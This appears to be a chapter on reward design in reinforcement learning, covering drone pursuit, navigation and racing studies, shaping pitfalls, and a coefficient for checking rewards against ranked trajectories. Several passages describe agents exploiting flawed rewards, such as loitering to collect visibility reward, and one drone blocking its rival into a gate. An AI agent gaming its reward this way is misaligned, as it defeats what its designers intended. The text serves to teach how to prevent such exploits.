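Most designers set some weights, train an agent, watch it, and adjust the weights. All eight groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues worked this way. Pothuri and colleagues likewise added their reward for an unbroken track after seeing training settle too early. Knox and colleagues accept tuning a shaping term like this, provided the designer keeps it separate from a fixed measure of the task. None of the eight driving papers with shaped rewards that they examined closely made that separation explicitly.

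*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) compares reward functions in a small grid world. The agent's task is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the food and water are in different corners. The researchers trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did at this task. The ranking at a discount factor of 0.99 was almost unrelated to the ranking at 0.8 (a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings). With one reward function, the agent spent about 94,000 steps without hunger over a training run at 0.8, but only about 12,600 at 0.99.

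A reward that works has been shown to work only with the settings the designer used. For example, the pursuit drone's visibility weight ranks the two catches correctly at 0.99 but wrongly at 0.999.

Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning to design a reward for the grid. Although the algorithms could learn from the plain task score, 97% of the participants added shaping. When the food and water were as far apart as possible, 53% of the final rewards were maximized by a policy that failed the task. Some participants tried several rewards and settled on one that was valid at least in the easy layouts. Of these, 68% had discarded another reward that did much better with some standard algorithm.

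The transcripts show that many of the invalid rewards came from rating situations one at a time. Most participants (83%) did this, giving the best situation the highest number and the worst the lowest, and only 30% mentioned that the agent would add these numbers up. One participant gave a moderate reward for being hungry but not thirsty, and the best policy under that reward was to stand at the water and drink forever. A designer can make the same mistake by giving an agent a small reward for each step it sees the target, on the reasoning that seeing the target is better than not seeing it.

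### From an ordering to a score

The crash test gives a yes or no for each pair. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned it into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks pairs of trajectories, and the coefficient measures how well the reward agrees. If there are no ties, it is

$$\sigma = \frac{\text{pairs in agreement} - \text{pairs in disagreement}}{\text{all pairs}},$$

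which runs from −1 to 1. The six trajectories of the pursuit drone make 15 pairs. If the designer ranks the quick catch first and keeps the rest in the order of the table, 14 pairs agree and one doesn't, so the coefficient is 0.87. With the one-sided approach term, three pairs disagree before discounting and it falls to 0.60.

Potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged as long as all the trajectories share the same distribution of starting states. However, the coefficient counts every pair equally, so 0.87 looks reassuring even though the one reversed pair is the one a capable pursuer would exploit. It also covers only trajectories that somebody thought to include.

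A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the coefficient helps people tune a reward. Eleven practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All of them could see the total reward of each trajectory in 15 ranked pairs, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on the final rewards of those six landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The standard errors are 18 and 20 points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Tuning was slow either way, taking an average of 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without.

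### What to record during training

As in hide-and-seek, total reward is a poor guide to progress. If the pursuit drone went from catching its target quickly to catching it late, its undiscounted total would rise from 12.8 to 16.0 even though it was performing worse. Plotting each term separately would show that the visibility reward rose by 4 points, the time penalty grew by 0.8, and the capture reward did not change.

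The designer also needs measurements that don't depend on the reward. Louette and colleagues report both the reward earned and how episodes ended, averaged over 20 training runs per variant. In the open arena, one variant learned to capture but had a lower return than the others that did. More of its episodes ended with the pursuers overshooting the evader and leaving the arena, which could explain the lower return. Measuring the time to capture would also reveal late catches.

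Another easy check is to compare the total rewards of timed-out and successful episodes. With the pursuit drone's reward, a timed-out episode can earn at most about 6 points before discounting, and an episode with a capture earns at least 9, apart from control effort. If the two ranges overlap, the designer should work out which term lets a timed-out episode earn as much as a successful one. In the grid experiments of Khabibullaev and Dandekar, the failed runs earned more by timing out than by reaching the goal. That didn't explain the failures, so an overlap is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the reward is at fault.

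### Paying once

If an agent can collect a reward repeatedly, the simplest repair is to give the reward only once per episode. For example, a pursuer might get 1 point for its first sighting of the evader and nothing for later ones, so it can't collect more of this bonus by loitering.

The policy needs a record of what it has already collected, as it does with the bonus for a closest approach. A pursuer that loses the evader also gets no reward for finding it again, which matters more in a chase than in a search for fixed objects.

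The designer can also penalize repetition. In *A drone that learns to efficiently find non-uniformly distributed objects* (2025), a drone searching farmland gets a reward for each object it correctly discovers and, to reduce looping, a penalty when it flies only over cells it has already visited. This penalty suits stationary objects, but an evader can move back into a cell that the pursuer has just searched, and the penalty would then discourage the pursuer from looking there.

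### Paying only when the condition holds

The visibility flag in the pursuit drone's reward is an example of gating, in which a term gives reward only if a separate test confirms that the agent has done what the term is meant to encourage. Similarly, Gavin and colleagues give their pursuer no reward when the evader leaves the arena by itself.

In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a language model a bonus for unusual solutions to maths problems, but only when the answer is correct. This gate prevents any wrong answer from outscoring a right one. They derive the bonus from a potential that isn't zero at the end of the answer, so the potential-based form alone wouldn't keep the best policy unchanged.

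A gate depends on the accuracy of its test. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* multiplies its centring reward by an image detector's confidence, which can be wrong. Gating also makes a reward sparser, so it gives less help to an agent that has not yet met the condition.

### Capping, and a navigator that combines the repairs

It matters whether the cap on a reward term applies to each step or to the whole episode. The fixed-wing project keeps the weight of its centring reward below the largest progress reward for one step, so that centring "nudges rather than overrides" the pursuit. An interceptor that trails its target for hundreds of steps could still collect far more from centring in total, so the per-step limit doesn't rule out loitering. Booth and colleagues observed a similar habit of judging rewards at single moments instead of adding them up over time.

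Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroVLN*, cap whole episodes, and combine this with a one-time payment and a gate. Their navigator follows spoken-style instructions through simulated buildings. A vision-language model looks at camera images and describes the next movement in words, and a second network carries it out. After each such round, the system receives

$$r_t = w_s S_t + w_a A_t + w_p\left[\frac{D}{D+d_t} - \frac{D}{D+d_{t-1}}\right] + w_i\left[\min(N, c_t) - \min(N, c_{t-1})\right].$$

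| Term | Pays for | Limit over an episode |
|---|---|---|
| $S_t$ | completing the task | once |
| $A_t$ | entering the goal region for the first time | once |
| Progress | shortening the walking distance $d$, relative to the starting distance $D$ | half of $w_p$ |
| Discovery | each new object relevant to the task, counted by $c$ | $N$ objects |

A depth check confirms that each object is visible before it counts. The progress term is two-sided, so walking back and forth earns nothing. An agent that starts 10 metres away earns 0.17 of $w_p$ for the first 5 metres and 0.33 for the last 5.

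Unlike potential-based shaping, the progress term used by Huang and colleagues doesn't reset the potential to zero at the end of an attempt. This matters because the algorithm makes eight attempts at each task and compares the total reward of each with the average of the other seven. If all eight fail under a sparse reward, their totals are equal and the algorithm learns nothing. Exact potential-based shaping wouldn't help, because it adds the same total to every attempt from the same start. Without the reset, a failed attempt that finishes nearer the goal scores higher. The progress term loses the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but partial credit for getting close can never exceed half of $w_p$.

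They removed the reward terms one at a time and tracked performance on 100 fixed episodes per benchmark. Without the first-arrival reward, the navigator reached the goal region much less often. Without the task-completion reward, it still reached the region but was worse at finishing the task, which on two of the three benchmarks means stopping there. Removing the progress or discovery reward made training weaker or less stable.

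With all four terms, success on one standard benchmark rose from 17.0% to 52.7%. The navigator entered the goal region in 66.7% of episodes, so in 14% it got there but failed to stop. Its paths were also much less direct than those of a competing system trained on the same episodes. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the navigator exploring alternative routes. The reward probably contributes, since it has no time penalty or discounting, so a detour doesn't lower the total reward if the navigator still arrives before the limit.

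### Replacing the distance term with fuzzy rules

A distance reward gives an agent no reason to slow down as it arrives. In *Fuzzy Logic Theory-based Adaptive Reward Shaping for Robust Reinforcement Learning (FARS)*, Şahin, Dang and colleagues (2026) wrote rules that reward a racing drone for flying fast when the next gate is far away and slowly when it is near. Fuzzy logic treats "near" and "fast" as matters of degree and blends the rules, so the reward changes gradually as the drone approaches.

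They compared two versions of these rules with a potential-based distance term on simulated zigzag courses. They ran training five times for each and tested every trained policy on 5,000 flights.

| Course | Fuzzy rules | Potential-based distance |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, 6 gates | above 95% at the last gate | about the same |
| Medium, 8 gates | above 90% | slightly higher |
| Hard, narrower and more sharply turned gates | above 90% for the better version, with little variation between runs | up to 95% in some runs, but varied widely |

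On the hard course, the fuzzy versions learned to pass gates after about 100 rounds of training, compared with about 150 for the potential-based drones. The separate reward curves show that the potential-based drones were also slower to learn to hover at the finish.

The results don't show that fuzzy logic was responsible, because the new term also uses the drone's speed, which the old one didn't, and rewards the current state instead of the change in potential. A drone moving slowly beside a gate could collect this reward at every step, although none of the results suggest that any did. The baseline is also uncertain, because its potential as printed grows with distance from the gate and would penalize approach. The code presumably reverses the sign. A potential that included speed would have been a fairer comparison.

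### Fading a term out

A designer can also use shaping early in training and then withdraw it. Knox and colleagues suggest this for crash penalties, starting with a small penalty so that an untrained agent doesn't learn to avoid moving, then raising it to its proper size as the agent improves. By the end, the agent is training on the true reward, so the best policy is the intended one.

In the walled arena, fading the pursuit drone's visibility weight from 0.02 to 0.015, rather than to zero, is enough to make the quick catch in the table score slightly higher than the late one. A lower final weight would leave more room for error.

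Knox and colleagues propose the method without testing it. The transition is likely to be difficult, because the critic's estimates go out of date each time the weights change. Fading also comes too late for an agent that is already stuck. If a pursuer has learned only to watch, withdrawing the reward for watching doesn't teach it how to make a catch.

### Racing on gates and laps alone

The most drastic repair is to drop the shaping and find another way to get learning started. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained racing drones without a progress or visibility term. A drone earns 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it behind its rival, and 50 for finishing a lap first. It loses points for crashes and abrupt turning commands. This reward is sparse compared with one given at every step, but it still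 guides the drone from gate to gate, and a pursuer has no such gates on the way to its target.

They first trained each drone alone, with either the usual straight-line progress reward or the sparse reward. Each figure is the share of 50 simulated three-lap runs that a drone completed.

| Track | Progress reward | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| Figure-eight | 100% | 100% |
| Figure-eight with obstacles | 0% | 98% |
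| Complex | 98% | 94% |
| Complex with obstacles | 0% | 0% |

The obstacles force a drone to fly away from the next gate before reaching it, and the progress reward penalizes this. On the open tracks, the progress reward made laps 10 to 12% faster. Nobody tried a progress reward based on path distance, so the zeros are evidence against using straight-line distance more than against progress rewards in general.

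The sparse reward worked much better when drones trained against a rival. These drones won 91% of their simulated races on average, including races on the complex track with obstacles, where the sparse reward had failed without a rival. They also kept more of their simulated speed in the real world than drones trained with a progress reward.

Competition made training less steady, and the drones sometimes crashed when a rival flew erratically. It also brings back an incentive that Gavin and colleagues took care to remove. A drone gains when its rival crashes, because it then earns the leader's reward at every remaining gate and the rival can no longer take the lap bonus. In one real race, a drone blocked its rival, causing it to hit a gate.

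These drones received the positions of the gates and the rival from a motion-capture system, so the experiment did not test whether a drone with a camera needs a reward for looking.

### Learning where to look

Robot soccer provides better evidence on that question. In *Learning Robot Soccer from Egocentric Vision with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Tirumala, Wulfmeier and colleagues trained humanoid robots to play one against one using a head-mounted camera. The reward had no term for finding or watching the ball, but the robots learned to turn and scan the pitch, and to move their heads to follow a rolling ball. After the ball left the image, the network's internal activity still contained a good estimate of its position.

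The robots also had help from memory, a critic that received the true positions during training, and data reused from earlier experiments. Training followed a curriculum in which separate networks first learned to stand up and to score against a weak opponent. The soccer reward came from an earlier project, and the claim that nothing extra was needed applies only to perception. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether a progress term is needed.

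*Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2025) provides the most direct test by removing the explicit ball-tracking rewards from a humanoid's training. The robot still kept its camera on the ball and kicked successfully. A robot has to see the ball to kick it, so the task already rewards looking. A pursuer that flies using images is in a similar position once it has found its target, except that walls can block its view, which doesn't happen on a soccer pitch.

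Some pursuit tasks need no shaping. In *Reinforcement learning for pursuit and evasion of microswimmers at low Reynolds number* (2021), two simulated swimmers sense each other only through disturbances in the water. The pursuer loses 1 point at each decision and the evader gains 1, with no term for distance or visibility. The pursuer can't end the game early by crashing, so it can't escape its time penalty as the wolf did. Each swimmer chooses among only three actions, which makes an accidental catch far more likely than it would be for a drone in a building.

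### Rewards written by language models

Language models can do part of the designer's work. In systems such as Eureka, a model writes the reward as code, trains agents on it, and revises the code based on the results. Muslimani and colleagues left such tools out of their spacecraft study because each candidate reward requires a training run, which takes too long for an interactive session.

This is still trial and error, although automated, and it can probably overfit as Booth and colleagues found people do. If every candidate reward is tested with the same algorithm and discount factor, the winner may have won because of those settings. Scoring a fixed set of trajectories takes almost no computing time, so such a system could reject a reward that scores watching the target above catching it before training any agents.
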